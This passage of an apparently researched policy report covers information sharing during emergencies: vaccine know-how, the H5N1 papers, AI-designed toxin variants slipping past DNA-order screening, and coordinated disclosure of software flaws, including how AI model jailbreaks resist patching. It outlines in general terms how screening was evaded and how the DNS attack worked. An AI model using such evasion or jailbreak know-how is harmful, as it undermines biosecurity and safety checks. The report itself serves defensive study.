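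South African enterprises had asked Moderna for help with lipid nanoparticles and other technology. Abbott found that Moderna had refused and had announced that it would build its own factory in Africa. The hub went ahead with a "Moderna-like" vaccine anyway, according to Health Policy Watch's *Wealthy countries urged to share 2 billion doses*. In February 2022 the Medicines Patent Pool (2022) gave Afrigen a 39-million-euro grant for work up to 2026.

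Moderna had pledged in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, so the hub's difficulty was close to a test of how useful an open patent is without the know-how. Freedom from lawsuits helps anyone trying to copy a product, so Jacobin's *Moderna’s Pledge Not to Enforce the Patents on Their COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021), an opinion article in a socialist magazine, went too far in calling the pledge worthless. But the copying was slow. In Devex's *South Africa's mRNA hub confronts old problems and new directions*, Afrigen's chief executive, Petro Terblanche, expected to need another 12 months for the first package of scaled-up technology and six more for a commercial version, and conceded that demand for a COVID-19 vaccine might be low by then. The hub's leaders also complained that Moderna's patents obstructed their longer-term plans, a problem the temporary pledge did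 little to resolve.

By June 2025 the hub had passed the basic technology to 15 partners in Latin America, Africa, Eastern Europe and Asia, the Medicines Patent Pool (2025) reported. *'Failure was Never an Option'* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that in May 2026 South Africa's regulator certified Afrigen's plant to make material for early clinical trials, the first such certificate for biological products in Africa. The partners are now working on products for dengue, cancer and foot-and-mouth disease, among others. Their main problem is finding buyers, because established companies can sell more cheaply.

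The hub succeeded in building skills for the next pandemic, but it came too late for COVID-19. Almost five years after its launch, it could supply early trials but not a vaccination campaign. It is uncertain how much of that time Moderna could have saved by sharing its trade secrets, but they stayed secret throughout the emergency.

### What companies did share

AstraZeneca refused to join the pool but licensed its vaccine to the Serum Institute of India, one of the world's largest vaccine makers. The University of Oxford had developed the vaccine with AstraZeneca, and the company agreed to keep it affordable. The Serum Institute's version cost about $3 a dose, with funding from the Gates Foundation, and India and other poorer countries bought it in large quantities. Two Chinese manufacturers, Sinovac and Sinopharm, and Russia's Gamaleya centre, encouraged by their governments, also licensed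 their vaccines to foreign producers.

AstraZeneca's contract let it choose which firm learned the process and hold that firm to the terms. C-TAP would have weakened that control. Abbott concludes that without enforceable agreements, investors would probably have kept technology inside their own companies, and vaccines would have arrived later.

But such contracts left much of the world relying on a few factories. COVAX, the international scheme for buying and distributing vaccines, counted on the Serum Institute for much of its supply. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the Indian government restricted exports. By the start of August COVAX had shipped 190 million doses, against a goal of 2 billion for the year.

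Antitrust law also discouraged rivals from talking to each other. Competitors who compare their capacity and production plans may be forming a cartel, or may look as if they are, a worry that AI companies share. In March 2020 the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission promised in their *Joint Antitrust Statement Regarding COVID-19* to review health-related proposals within seven days of receiving all the information they needed, instead of the usual several months. They also noted that sharing technical know-how, as opposed to prices or costs, could be lawful.

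Five distributors of medical supplies asked the Department of Justice on March 30, 2020 for clearance to work together, and received it on April 4 (Department of Justice, 2020). They could cooperate to find masks, gowns and medicines and send them where the government directed, but each could share commercially sensitive data only with the government agency that asked for it.

A July letter from the Department of Justice (2020) dealt with manufacturing secrets in more detail. Six companies, including Eli Lilly, Amgen and AstraZeneca, were developing antibody treatments for COVID-19. Few plants in the world could make antibodies on an industrial scale, and adapting one to a new antibody could take several months. By one estimate, the United States would need at least 25 million doses, nearly half the number of antibody doses sold there in a year. The companies wanted to prepare before anyone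 knew whose treatment would work.

The companies asked on July 15 to exchange details of their plants, manufacturing processes and raw materials, and the department agreed on July 23. The clearance lasted one year and excluded prices, commercial terms, and research and sales plans. Some of the cooperation had evidently begun before the department issued its letter. The clearance doesn't prove that the exchange produced any extra doses.

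The European Commission's *Comfort letter* (2020) took two days. An association of generic drug makers applied on April 6 to coordinate supplies of sedatives, muscle relaxants and other medicines for patients in intensive care, and on April 8 the Commission replied that it had no objection. It was the Commission's first letter of this kind in almost 20 years, according to Morgan Lewis' *The return of the comfort letter*, from a law firm. The conditions were strict:

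- any manufacturer could join;
- the group had to keep minutes of every meeting and give the Commission copies of its agreements;
- the association or an outside firm would collect each company's data and show the others only totals;
- nobody could discuss prices;
- the cooperation would end when the risk of shortages did.

The European Commission took six days to issue a second letter, *Comfort letter* (2021), which cleared an event where vaccine producers could meet contract manufacturers and suppliers.

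All of these companies wanted to cooperate but feared breaking the law. Fast clearance removed that fear with little downside, and its conditions kept the companies' most sensitive commercial data separate. Clearance could not change Moderna's refusal to help the hub, because Moderna had not refused for legal reasons.

### Was secrecy or capacity the real limit?

After no company joined C-TAP, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) to suspend its main intellectual property rules for COVID-19 products. The United States and the European Union were still blocking the proposal in April 2021. In 2022, after more than a year of argument, the WTO agreed to a much narrower waiver that eased the rules on exporting vaccines made under compulsory licences.

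Supporters of wider sharing said factories were ready to make the vaccines. Indonesia's health minister, Budi Gunadi Sadikin, claimed his country could make 550 million doses a year if companies shared their know-how, according to Health Policy Watch's *Indonesia and Bangladesh Reveal Massive Untapped Vaccine Production Capacity at C-TAP Anniversary*. Matthew Kavanagh, a global health researcher at Georgetown University, told the Los Angeles Times that the companies' wish to keep their monopoly was the "sole reason" other makers were not producing the vaccines widely.

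Trade secrets were probably not the only obstacle to making more COVID-19 vaccines. Johnson & Johnson's main contractor failed at manufacturing, Novavax struggled to get ingredients, and AstraZeneca had trouble starting production, though each company had full access to its own secrets. Abbott found no evidence that any of the ten developers threatened to sue over patents or trade secrets during the emergency. New manufacturers would have faced the same shortages of materials and trained staff, and then needed regulators' approval. Abbott thought South Africa might have struggled to produce an mRNA vaccine at scale in time even with Moderna's help. Abbott declined to say whether waiving intellectual property would have sped up vaccination, because the evidence was too limited.

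Know-how is part of manufacturing capacity, although the dispute treats secrecy and capacity as competing explanations. An equipped factory can't make a vaccine until someone has taught its staff how, and the Serum Institute shows how much a capable manufacturer can do after that. Secrecy probably made little difference to supply in the first months of 2021, when even the companies that owned the secrets were struggling with production. It mattered more later, because factories that began learning in mid-2020 might have been producing by 2022. The waiver was a poor remedy either way, because suspending a trade secret's legal protection lets people use the secret if they already have it but doesn't give them access to it.

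Governments had their best chance to obtain the know-how when they were negotiating vaccine funding and purchases. By the time C-TAP was asking companies to share it voluntarily in 2021, the buyers had already signed their contracts. Most advance purchase agreements left the intellectual property with the companies. Abbott examined ten cases and found no funder that had required a developer to make its technology generally available. Some contracts did require a company that failed to deliver to transfer its technology to another producer, but this protected only the buyer and did not address shortages elsewhere. Requiring broader sharing might have put some companies off or slowed the negotiations.

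## Restricting hazardous biology papers, from bird flu to AI protein design

In 2011, scientists wrote two papers on bird flu and wanted to publish everything. In 2023, Microsoft researchers found that AI-designed proteins could get past the safety checks on DNA orders, and they also wanted to publish, though more cautiously. The danger of the information delayed publication in both cases, and commercial secrecy played almost no part. Officials tried to limit the details of the bird flu papers to people who needed them, but gave up after about three months. The Microsoft team made a similar arrangement work, but spent well over a year designing it.

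### The dispute over the bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but about 60% of the people known to have caught it by 2012 had died. In 2011 two groups made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for humans. Until then nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent one to *Nature*. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, Fouchier called his version "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

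The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies. After the journals recognised the danger, the government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an independent expert committee. The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government announced the recommendation on December 20, 2011, in an official statement collected in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The recommendation was not binding, but the government agreed with it and said it was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need.

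WHO had a different worry, and warned on December 30 that the research must not undermine a new agreement on sharing flu viruses. Its member states had agreed in May 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, to share samples of dangerous flu viruses in return for a share of the benefits. The virus samples for both studies had come through WHO's network.

On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind, and the journals postponed publication. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* records that the scientists later extended the pause and ended it after a year. The pause allowed time for discussion, but it could not settle what to do with the existing results.

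WHO brought 22 people to Geneva on February 16 and 17, including the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security, they read both papers in full and in redacted form. They agreed that redaction would not work for these two papers, and they preferred full publication after a public explanation of the work and a safety review.

The American board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised manuscripts, new unpublished data and a classified briefing. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (NSABB, 2012) reports unanimous support for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and a 12 to 6 vote for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision. The majority thought nobody could readily misuse the revised papers in the near term. They also expected the findings to help countries watch for dangerous strains, and feared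 that withholding them would damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could be used directly to cause harm, and doubted that existing surveillance could make much use of it soon.

The US government accepted the advice in April, but the Dutch government held that Fouchier needed a licence under European rules to send his manuscript to an American journal, because doing so would export sensitive technology. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* had noted that export controls might affect publication. Fouchier objected but applied, and received the licence in late April. Of the restrictions governments had discussed for the text itself, the licence requirement was the only one with legal force. Nature published Kawaoka's paper online on May 2, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

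### Why need-to-know sharing failed

The board had always meant to let some people see the details. Laboratories that monitor bird flu could have used them to recognise a worrying strain, and vaccine developers might have benefited too. But those laboratories were in many countries, and somebody had to decide which of them qualified for access.

Participants at the Geneva meeting asked what the criteria would be and which organisation would apply them, but found no practical answer. Ken Berns, a member of the American board, said of that job in *One Study, Two Paths* that "no agency was willing to take it on".

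The legal basis was also unclear. An American committee could only advise, one of the laboratories was Dutch, and the recipients would have been subject to dozens of legal systems. Participants in Geneva thought national and international legislation was too complex for anyone to set up such a scheme quickly, and that countries would first have to agree on security, governance and liability. *One Study, Two Paths* also points out that classifying the research could have weakened cooperation under the treaty that bans biological weapons.

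Even if someone had agreed to control access and the law had been clear, the details would have been hard to keep secret. Each additional laboratory that received them would have had another copy that could leak. The methods were already widely used, so participants in Geneva expected that knowledgeable scientists could work out what the journals had removed. Redaction would probably have delayed an ordinary public health laboratory more than a skilled attacker.

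Accounts differ on how much these practical problems influenced the board's reversal. Berns presented them as the real reason, whereas the board, in its report, put more weight on its new assessment of the danger. The board also urged the government to build a system for selective sharing, because riskier findings were likely to follow. This suggests that most members still believed in restricted access but had concluded that it wasn't available for these papers. Microsoft's researchers needed such a system more than a decade later and had to design one themselves.

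### AI-designed proteins and DNA orders

To make a newly designed protein, a scientist usually starts by ordering DNA that encodes it. The companies that make DNA check the customer's identity and compare the order with known dangerous sequences. In October 2023, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft used freely available AI design software to generate, on a computer, sequences for thousands of altered versions of the poison ricin. When DNA companies ran these sequences through their screening, nearly all passed.

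Horvitz and Wittmann were preparing the work for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. *Preventing the next bioweapon* (The Tech, 2025) reports that a biosecurity official from the White House National Security Council came to the workshop holding their paper and advised Horvitz not to distribute it. The researchers instead contacted the people who could repair the screening software and kept the finding confidential during the repairs.

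The larger study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), tested whether the repairs worked for proteins other than ricin. Members of the team said in a Microsoft podcast that they chose 72 proteins, made up of 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins. They generated more than 70,000 variants and used software to estimate which ones were likely to keep the original protein's shape, and so perhaps its function. They then compared how many variants the screening tools caught before and after the repairs.

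Before the repairs, results varied greatly between tools. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reported that one tool flagged about 23% of the variants, and that detection of the ricin variants fell to zero in some cases. After most providers had upgraded, the average was 72%, though this can't be compared directly with the 23% from a single tool. The 72% also includes many variants that probably wouldn't work. Among those most likely to work, the upgraded tools caught about 97% on average. The team relied on computer predictions and made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic.

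The repair was much faster than the publication. Wittmann recalled that all the major screening platforms fixed the original flaw within a week or two. Extending and testing the fix was part of ten months of confidential work, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. Around July 2024 the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium about the flaw and how to get the updated software. The consortium is an association of DNA makers that now has more than 40 members. Many of them compete fiercely, but they all had an interest in keeping dangerous orders out, and the member who presented the work said the others were grateful.

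Deciding what to publish took another year or more. Some of the experts and officials the team consulted wanted full disclosure, while others warned that the details could help an attacker. A preprint in December 2024 left much out. Science rejected the first version it received because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study, and the reviewers asked for sensitive details that the team had withheld. Horvitz told The Tech that this wasn't surprising, since the team had withheld those details to keep bad actors from replicating the designs.

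The team gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that controls access to it. Science published the paper in October 2025 with much more information than the preprint had contained. The restricted material falls into three tiers: the altered sequences, those sequences together with the screening results, and the software that produced them. The team decided what to release by asking whether each item would make an attacker's work easier than the public design tools already did. That test let them release more than they had first planned.

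Anyone who wants the restricted material tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do with it. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to share the material. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said the committee starts by assuming that most people should get access and looks for reasons to refuse. People without a recognised institution can explain why they lack one. If the committee refuses, it tells the applicant why and invites a reply. This process is friendlier to outsiders than a list of approved laboratories would be, though it depends on the committee reading unusual applications generously.

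The scheme also allows material to be made public as its risk falls, and lets another trusted organisation take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft's team gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. Horvitz believes no leading scientific journal had formally accepted such an arrangement before.

### What had changed since 2012

The most important difference was that the protein study came with a fix that a fairly small number of identifiable organisations could apply. Those organisations got what they needed almost at once, without a public paper. The bird flu papers described a threat that might arise in nature, and the people who could watch for it worked in laboratories across the world, so a list of likely recipients would have been long, incomplete and politically contentious.

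Science also withheld less in 2025 than the American board had wanted to withhold from the two bird flu papers. The board had wanted to remove their core methods and data, so readers would have had to take the main finding on trust. In 2025, Science published the evidence that AI could defeat DNA screening and left out files that would mainly have saved an attacker some work. According to Alexanian, people who had read vaguer warnings about AI and biology found this paper more convincing because it included data.

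IBBIS had also agreed to do the work that no agency would take on in 2012. As a private organisation, it could act without a treaty or a new law. This made the scheme quicker to start than anything governments might have negotiated, but it leaves IBBIS with little power. If an approved user leaks a file, the contract may give grounds for a complaint, but nobody can recover the file. Microsoft also funded IBBIS, which controls access to data from Microsoft's own researchers. This seems harmless here, because Microsoft was pressing for publication. It would be more worrying if a company had a commercial reason to keep critics away from the evidence.

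The bird flu papers would also have been a harder test of the IBBIS scheme. A toxin harms the people exposed to it, whereas an altered flu virus could spread around the world, so a single leak could matter far more. The repaired screening also won't stay adequate without further work. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at the DNA company Twist Bioscience, noted that the study's design tools were two years old when it was published, and wanted someone to repeat the exercise every six months.

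The speed of the first repair is encouraging for an AI emergency. The hazard of publishing details delayed the public account by almost two years, but competing companies were still able to fix their software within weeks because the researchers knew whom to call and had something useful to give them.

### Grading biological data before publication

The American board complained in 2012 that it was too late to discover a dual-use problem once a manuscript was finished. Proposals published in 2026 would have scientists and officials decide on restrictions earlier, and for whole classes of data. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (January 2026) suggested sorting AI biology tools by risk and verifying the users of the riskier ones. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026), by a researcher at an American engineering biology consortium, proposed managed access to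 biological data, partly because the data is now held in separate collections that don't work together.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed scheme, which covers data that could enable an AI model to design more dangerous pathogens. Some developers already leave virus data out of training, which worsened the performance of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, on virus-related tasks. But someone else can add the data back if it remains on the public internet. Jassi Pannu, one of the scientists behind the scheme, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that developers have no expert guidance on which data to exclude and must make their best guess.

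The scheme has five levels, which in general terms work like this.

| Level | Kind of data | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | Data on how animal viruses might cross into new hosts | Verified identity |
| 3 | Data on what makes human viruses harmful or hard to treat | Approval of the intended use |
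| 4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening in advance and the closest monitoring |

*Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast with Pannu, estimates that 1% of biological data would be restricted. For data at the upper levels, scientists would send their code to a secure computing environment instead of downloading the data, and only checked results could leave. Health researchers already work with patients' records this way. Training large AI models this way would be harder because it needs far more computing power.

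Bloomfield and colleagues also address who would decide, the question over which the redaction plan failed. They want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board that would write precise rules, so that similar cases get similar treatment. Scientists would classify their own projects before collecting data, and trained committees would check the classification by a fixed deadline. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. These protections respond to complaints about NIH's control of human genetic data, where committees can take months and refused applicants have little or no chance of appeal. The rules would also bind private laboratories, where most American research policies have relied on voluntary promises.

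The restrictions would cover only new data, since nobody can withdraw what is already public, which makes the scheme more practical but less protective. The scheme could also restrict the wrong data, because its levels assume that experimental measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous in training than its genetic sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences, and if future models learn enough from them, the levels would need revision. The scheme would also need other countries to adopt similar rules, as the separate decisions by Dutch and American authorities in 2012 suggest.

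A pandemic would be the hardest test of the levels, and *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how they would have worked in the outbreak's early days. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak, but someone has to recognise the outbreak first. In the first days of January 2020, the officials best placed to declare an exemption were forbidding publication. Under the draft levels, the first SARS-CoV-2 genome would have been at least level 1 data. Registration alone might have caused little delay, but data on how new variants escaped immunity, which vaccine designers needed later, would have been at level 3 or 4 without the exemption. The exemption would be safer if it took effect as soon as a laboratory reported a new human pathogen, rather than when a government admitted there was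 an outbreak.

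## How rival companies keep software flaws secret until a fix is ready

Microsoft's protein researchers first told the people who could repair DNA screening, then published the details later. In software this is called coordinated disclosure, and companies have used it for decades, often for flaws that affect several competitors at once. They agree to an embargo, which keeps the flaw secret until a set date so that they have time to prepare a fix. Rivals have kept such agreements for months, which is encouraging for an AI emergency. But the method works only if somebody can make a fix and users will install it, and many dangerous findings about AI models have no such fix.

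### From private report to public notice

Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company that makes the software, usually called the vendor. If several vendors' products have the same flaw, or the finder doesn't know whom to tell, a coordinator can pass on the report. The vendor confirms that the flaw is real, judges how serious it is, writes and tests a patch, and agrees on a disclosure date with the finder. On that date it releases the patch with a public notice describing the flaw.

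The coordinator is often CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *CVD Guide*, anyone who knows of a flaw should keep asking what to do with the information and who else to tell. Art Manion, a CERT/CC manager, told the US Senate that the process is finished only when users have widely installed the patch (*Written Testimony of Art Manion*, 2018).

The finder and the vendor tend to disagree about when to make a flaw public. A vendor that thinks nobody else knows of the flaw has little reason to hurry. For more than a decade, Google's security researchers let vendors choose the date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Google then set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's software and other companies'. The team gives vendors 90 days, then publishes the flaw whether or not a patch exists.

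Google Project Zero (2019) describes its 90-day deadline for fixing flaws as an attempt to be ambitious, fair and achievable. The number has no technical basis, and it became common largely because it worked. By July 2025, the team had published 95 of 2,131 flaws before a patch was available, and one vendor had become 40% faster at responding. If a vendor meets the deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days before giving details, so that users have time to update. If attackers are already using a flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90.

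Publishing an unfixed flaw could help attackers, but Project Zero argues that an attack usually needs several flaws, and that anyone skilled enough to build one from a single report could have found other flaws anyway. This argument is persuasive for most flaws, but much less so for a flaw that alone is enough to hijack a large part of the internet.

### The 2008 flaw in the internet's address system

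In early 2008 the American security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw of that kind in the domain name system, which translates names such as google.com into the numeric addresses that computers use. A server that doesn't know an address asks another server and accepts the first reply with the right identification number, which is one of 65,536 possible values. An attacker could send forged replies with guessed numbers, but once the real reply arrived, the server stored it and stopped asking, so the attacker got few chances.

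Kaminsky realised that an attacker could make the server look up one invented name after another, such as 1.google.com and 2.google.com. Each name gave the attacker another chance to forge a reply, and one successful forgery could redirect all of Google's traffic. In tests the attack took as little as ten seconds, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008).

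The flaw was in the design of the system, so nearly every vendor's software had it. Sixteen engineers and other experts met in secret at Microsoft's offices near Seattle on March 31. Santa Clara Magazine's *Internet we have a problem* reports that they came from companies including Microsoft, Cisco and Sun, some from as far away as Finland, and that many did not know why they were there until Kaminsky began to speak.

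They agreed on a stopgap that made servers vary a second number in each request, so that an attacker would need about a billion guesses instead of tens of thousands. The stopgap also hid the exact flaw. Everyone had to release the patch on the same day. Attackers study patches to find the flaws being fixed, so the first company to publish would have exposed the customers of all the others.

*Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008) recounts how CERT/CC contacted about 150 vendors. CERT/CC's first message gave no details and asked only which vendors had written their own address software. A later message explained the flaw and the timetable. The flaw stayed secret for more than three months, and the companies released their patches together on July 8.

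Kaminsky then asked other researchers not to speculate about the flaw for 30 days. Some suspected a publicity stunt. Server operators also reasonably complained that they had to change a critical system without knowing what the patch was for, and the patch broke some corporate firewalls. Kaminsky won over two prominent doubters by explaining the flaw to them on a conference call. Soon afterwards a German researcher, Halvar Flake, published a guess about the flaw, and on July 21 a full explanation appeared briefly on the website of one doubter's employer. Attack code was available two days later, and by July 30 investigators had confirmed real attacks.

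Kaminsky presented the details on August 6, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internet security flaw described as worst in 10 years* (2008). By then most large American companies had installed the patch, but 30 to 40% of the internet's name servers were still vulnerable. Faber concluded that the months of private preparation added very little risk, and that the early leak let attacks begin before users finished patching.

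### Spectre and Meltdown

In June 2017 Google Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm, three competing chip designers, about flaws later named Spectre and Meltdown. To save time, modern processors predict which instructions they will need next and run them early. An attacker could use the traces this left to read protected memory, including passwords and encryption keys. The risk was greatest for cloud companies because they run different customers' programs on the same machine.

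Fixing the Meltdown and Spectre flaws required changes to chips, operating systems and cloud services, so Google extended its usual 90-day disclosure deadline to 216 days. The companies agreed to make the flaws public on January 9, 2018, and told others about them in stages.

| When | Who learned of the flaws |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Intel, AMD and Arm |
| Around late October | More of the developers who maintain Linux, a widely used free operating system |
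| Later, but before publication | Selected customers, including computer makers and large cloud companies |
| Around Christmas | Developers of BSD, another family of free operating systems |
| January 3, 2018 | The public, smaller cloud companies, CERT/CC, and the US government's own cyber response team, US-CERT |

The secret came out six days early because of the repair work. Linux developers write most of their code in public, and they had given a different reason for the Meltdown patches. Outsiders noticed that Linux's leader, Linus Torvalds, was accepting the patches without the usual resistance, even though they slowed Linux down. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* reports that the companies moved publication forward after experts worked out what such patches were for.

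The US government was angry to have been left out. Of the 12 companies that senators questioned, only IBM said it had warned the government in advance, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018). However, Arm told the July hearing that it had also done so. Senators were especially unhappy that Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, had known about the flaws before US agencies did.

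Intel (2018) replied in a letter to Congress that it had told only companies that could help protect users, and had planned to brief governments shortly before January 9. It argued that telling the operators of power grids or hospitals would not have produced patches any sooner and would have made a leak more likely. This is a good argument about writing patches but a weaker one about installing them, because the people who had to decide whether to update a hospital's computers needed time to understand the problem. Manion thought the companies had put too much weight on preventing a leak, and that the surprise had pulled many organisations away from more pressing security work.

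Vendors had some reason to be wary of governments, which can be both their customers and their regulators. A company that tells one government must also decide which others to tell. Short notice would not have solved the problem either. Microsoft has a programme that warns selected governments five days before planned publication, but this secret came out six days early, before that warning was due.

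The chip companies had a security reason for secrecy, but it gave companies inside the embargo a head start in the market, and smaller cloud companies had a grievance about this. *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (Edge, 2018) describes a developers' panel where Jonathan Corbet, who edits a Linux news site, warned that telling only the largest cloud companies puts their competitors at a disadvantage.

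The excluded companies organised quickly. Scaleway, a French hosting company, contacted OVH and Packet, and they began sharing news of fixes in a common chat channel. DatacenterDynamics' *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre* reports that Amazon's cloud division later joined. Exoscale, another small provider that took part, still complained in *Update on Spectre and Meltdown mitigations* that Intel's poor communication had left almost everybody unprepared.

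Secrecy probably also made some patches worse. Few people could test the Spectre fixes before release, and Corbet said some did not fix what they were supposed to. One Windows update stopped certain computers with AMD chips from starting. But Kees Cook, a Google engineer on the same panel, pointed out that if the news had broken in July 2017, users would have waited months for any fix. Cook blamed the choice of whom to notify rather than the embargo, and that seems right.

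### How many people can keep a secret

CERT/CC usually notifies more organisations than the chip companies did. Manion knew of only a few leaks by organisations CERT/CC had told, across tens of thousands of cases over 30 years. Project Zero prefers to tell few people, and by default it won't tell organisations that only use the faulty product, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower patches.

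A simple formula shows what they are trading off. Suppose that n insiders know of a flaw, that each leaks it at a rate of p a month, and that outsiders rediscover it at a rate of r a month. The secret then ends at a combined rate of np + r, and the probability that it survives an embargo of T months is:

exp(−(np + r)T)

With invented monthly rates of p = 1% and r = 5%, and T = 6 months, ten insiders give a combined rate of 0.15 a month, or 0.9 over six months. The probability that the flaw stays secret is then exp(−0.9), or about 41%. With a hundred insiders, the six-month total is 6.3 and the probability falls to about 0.2%.

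| Who knows | Length of embargo | Rediscovery rate a month | Chance the secret holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 insiders | 6 months | 5% | 41% |
| 100 insiders | 6 months | 5% | 0.2% |
| 100 insiders | 26 days | 5% | 41% |
| 10 insiders, joined by 90 more for the last week | 6 months | 5% | 33% |
| 10 insiders | 6 months | 50% | 3% |
| 10 insiders | 2 weeks | 50% | 76% |

Telling more organisations about a flaw helps more defenders prepare, but the secret is likely to leak sooner. The fourth row shows why companies tell people in stages. Giving 90 more organisations a week's notice raises the chance of a leak by eight percentage points, whereas telling them at the start would make a leak almost certain. However, a week may be too short for them to do much.

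The formula assumes that insiders leak independently and that the rates stay constant. But a single intruder on a shared mailing list can expose everyone's secret at once, and the danger rises as patches near release, as it did with Linux. An attacker may also rediscover the flaw and say nothing, in which case the embargo has failed without the insiders knowing.

A leak rate of 1% a month is probably too high an estimate for vendors with a direct interest in the fix. CERT/CC contacted 150 vendors in 2008, and the secret lasted three months. If each vendor had leaked at that rate, the chance of this would have been about 1%. This one success may have been luck, and some of the vendors may never have received the details, but it suggests that a fairly large group can keep a secret for a short time if its members all need the same patch.

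### Whether AI makes embargoes pointless

AI tools mainly affect r, because a model that finds a flaw for one person can find it for another. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to a mailing list on open-source security, argued that people should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public. Dahlman (2026), in the same discussion, thought this depended on the cost of finding the flaw, and distinguished flaws that a small model finds on a home computer from those that take tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Dahlman also noted that AI has sped up finding flaws more than fixing them, and that dropping the embargo wouldn't speed up the fixes.

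Patches are also riskier to publish than they used to be. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security researcher Himanshu Anand thinks AI has undermined the 90-day limit, which assumes that whoever reports a flaw is probably the only person who has found it.

An incident in May 2026 fits these fears, although nobody has shown that AI was involved. Hyunwoo Kim reported two Linux flaws, together called Dirty Frag, to the Linux maintainers at the end of April. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) recounts that Kim sent the details to a private list for Linux distributors on May 7, and that someone unconnected with Kim's report published working attack code for one of the flaws the same day. Because this broke the embargo, Kim published everything with the distributors' agreement. The Record's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel hit by second major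 bug* reported that nobody knew who the third party was. That person may have discovered the flaw independently or studied the patches that Kim had already sent to a developers' mailing list.

*SoK* (2026), a November review of AI's ability to find software flaws, found no noticeable change in how long vendors take to fix them. The developers of Google's Chrome browser took a median of 50 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders in 2020 to 2023, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. They were faster when the report credited an AI system, taking 16 to 26 days. Attackers have not become noticeably quicker either. For flaws that the US cybersecurity agency listed as exploited within 90 days of publication, the median time from publication to listing was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026.

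So embargoes still work for companies with large security teams, but volunteers have more trouble. AI now finds so many flaws that some volunteer maintainers have asked for fewer reports, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The attack figures also include only attacks that someone noticed, so they can't show how often criminals or spies find a flaw during the embargo. A sensible response to both problems would be to shorten embargoes for flaws that were easy to find and lengthen them for flaws that were hard to find.

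### Where the method fails for AI models

Some flaws in AI models can't be patched the way ordinary software flaws can. A programmer can often trace a software flaw to particular lines of code and rewrite them, but a model's behaviour comes from its weights. If someone finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules), the developer can retrain the model or filter its inputs and outputs. These measures usually make the attack harder but don't rule out variations of it. An embargo that waits for a complete fix might therefore never end. The nearest precedent is Spectre. Most of its variants needed new chips, and the companies published once they had partial fixes.

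Fixes may not carry over between AI models, either. In 2008 every vendor could make the same change to its address software. One jailbreak can work on several companies' models, but because those companies trained their models differently and use different filters, each may have to develop and test its own defence. They would then have to keep the jailbreak secret until the slowest company had finished.

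Developers cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Old software is also hard to remove, but owners usually have a reason to update it because its flaws endanger them. With an open-weight model, the danger may come from the owner. Someone who wants help with an attack will keep the faulty version regardless of when the flaw is published.

AI developers also lack good arrangements for telling one another about flaws. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents, run by AI companies, security organisations and public databases. It found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. A researcher who wants every affected company to know must report to each one separately, on forms with 7 to 53 fields. If the researcher tells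 only one company, competition may deter that company from warning the others.

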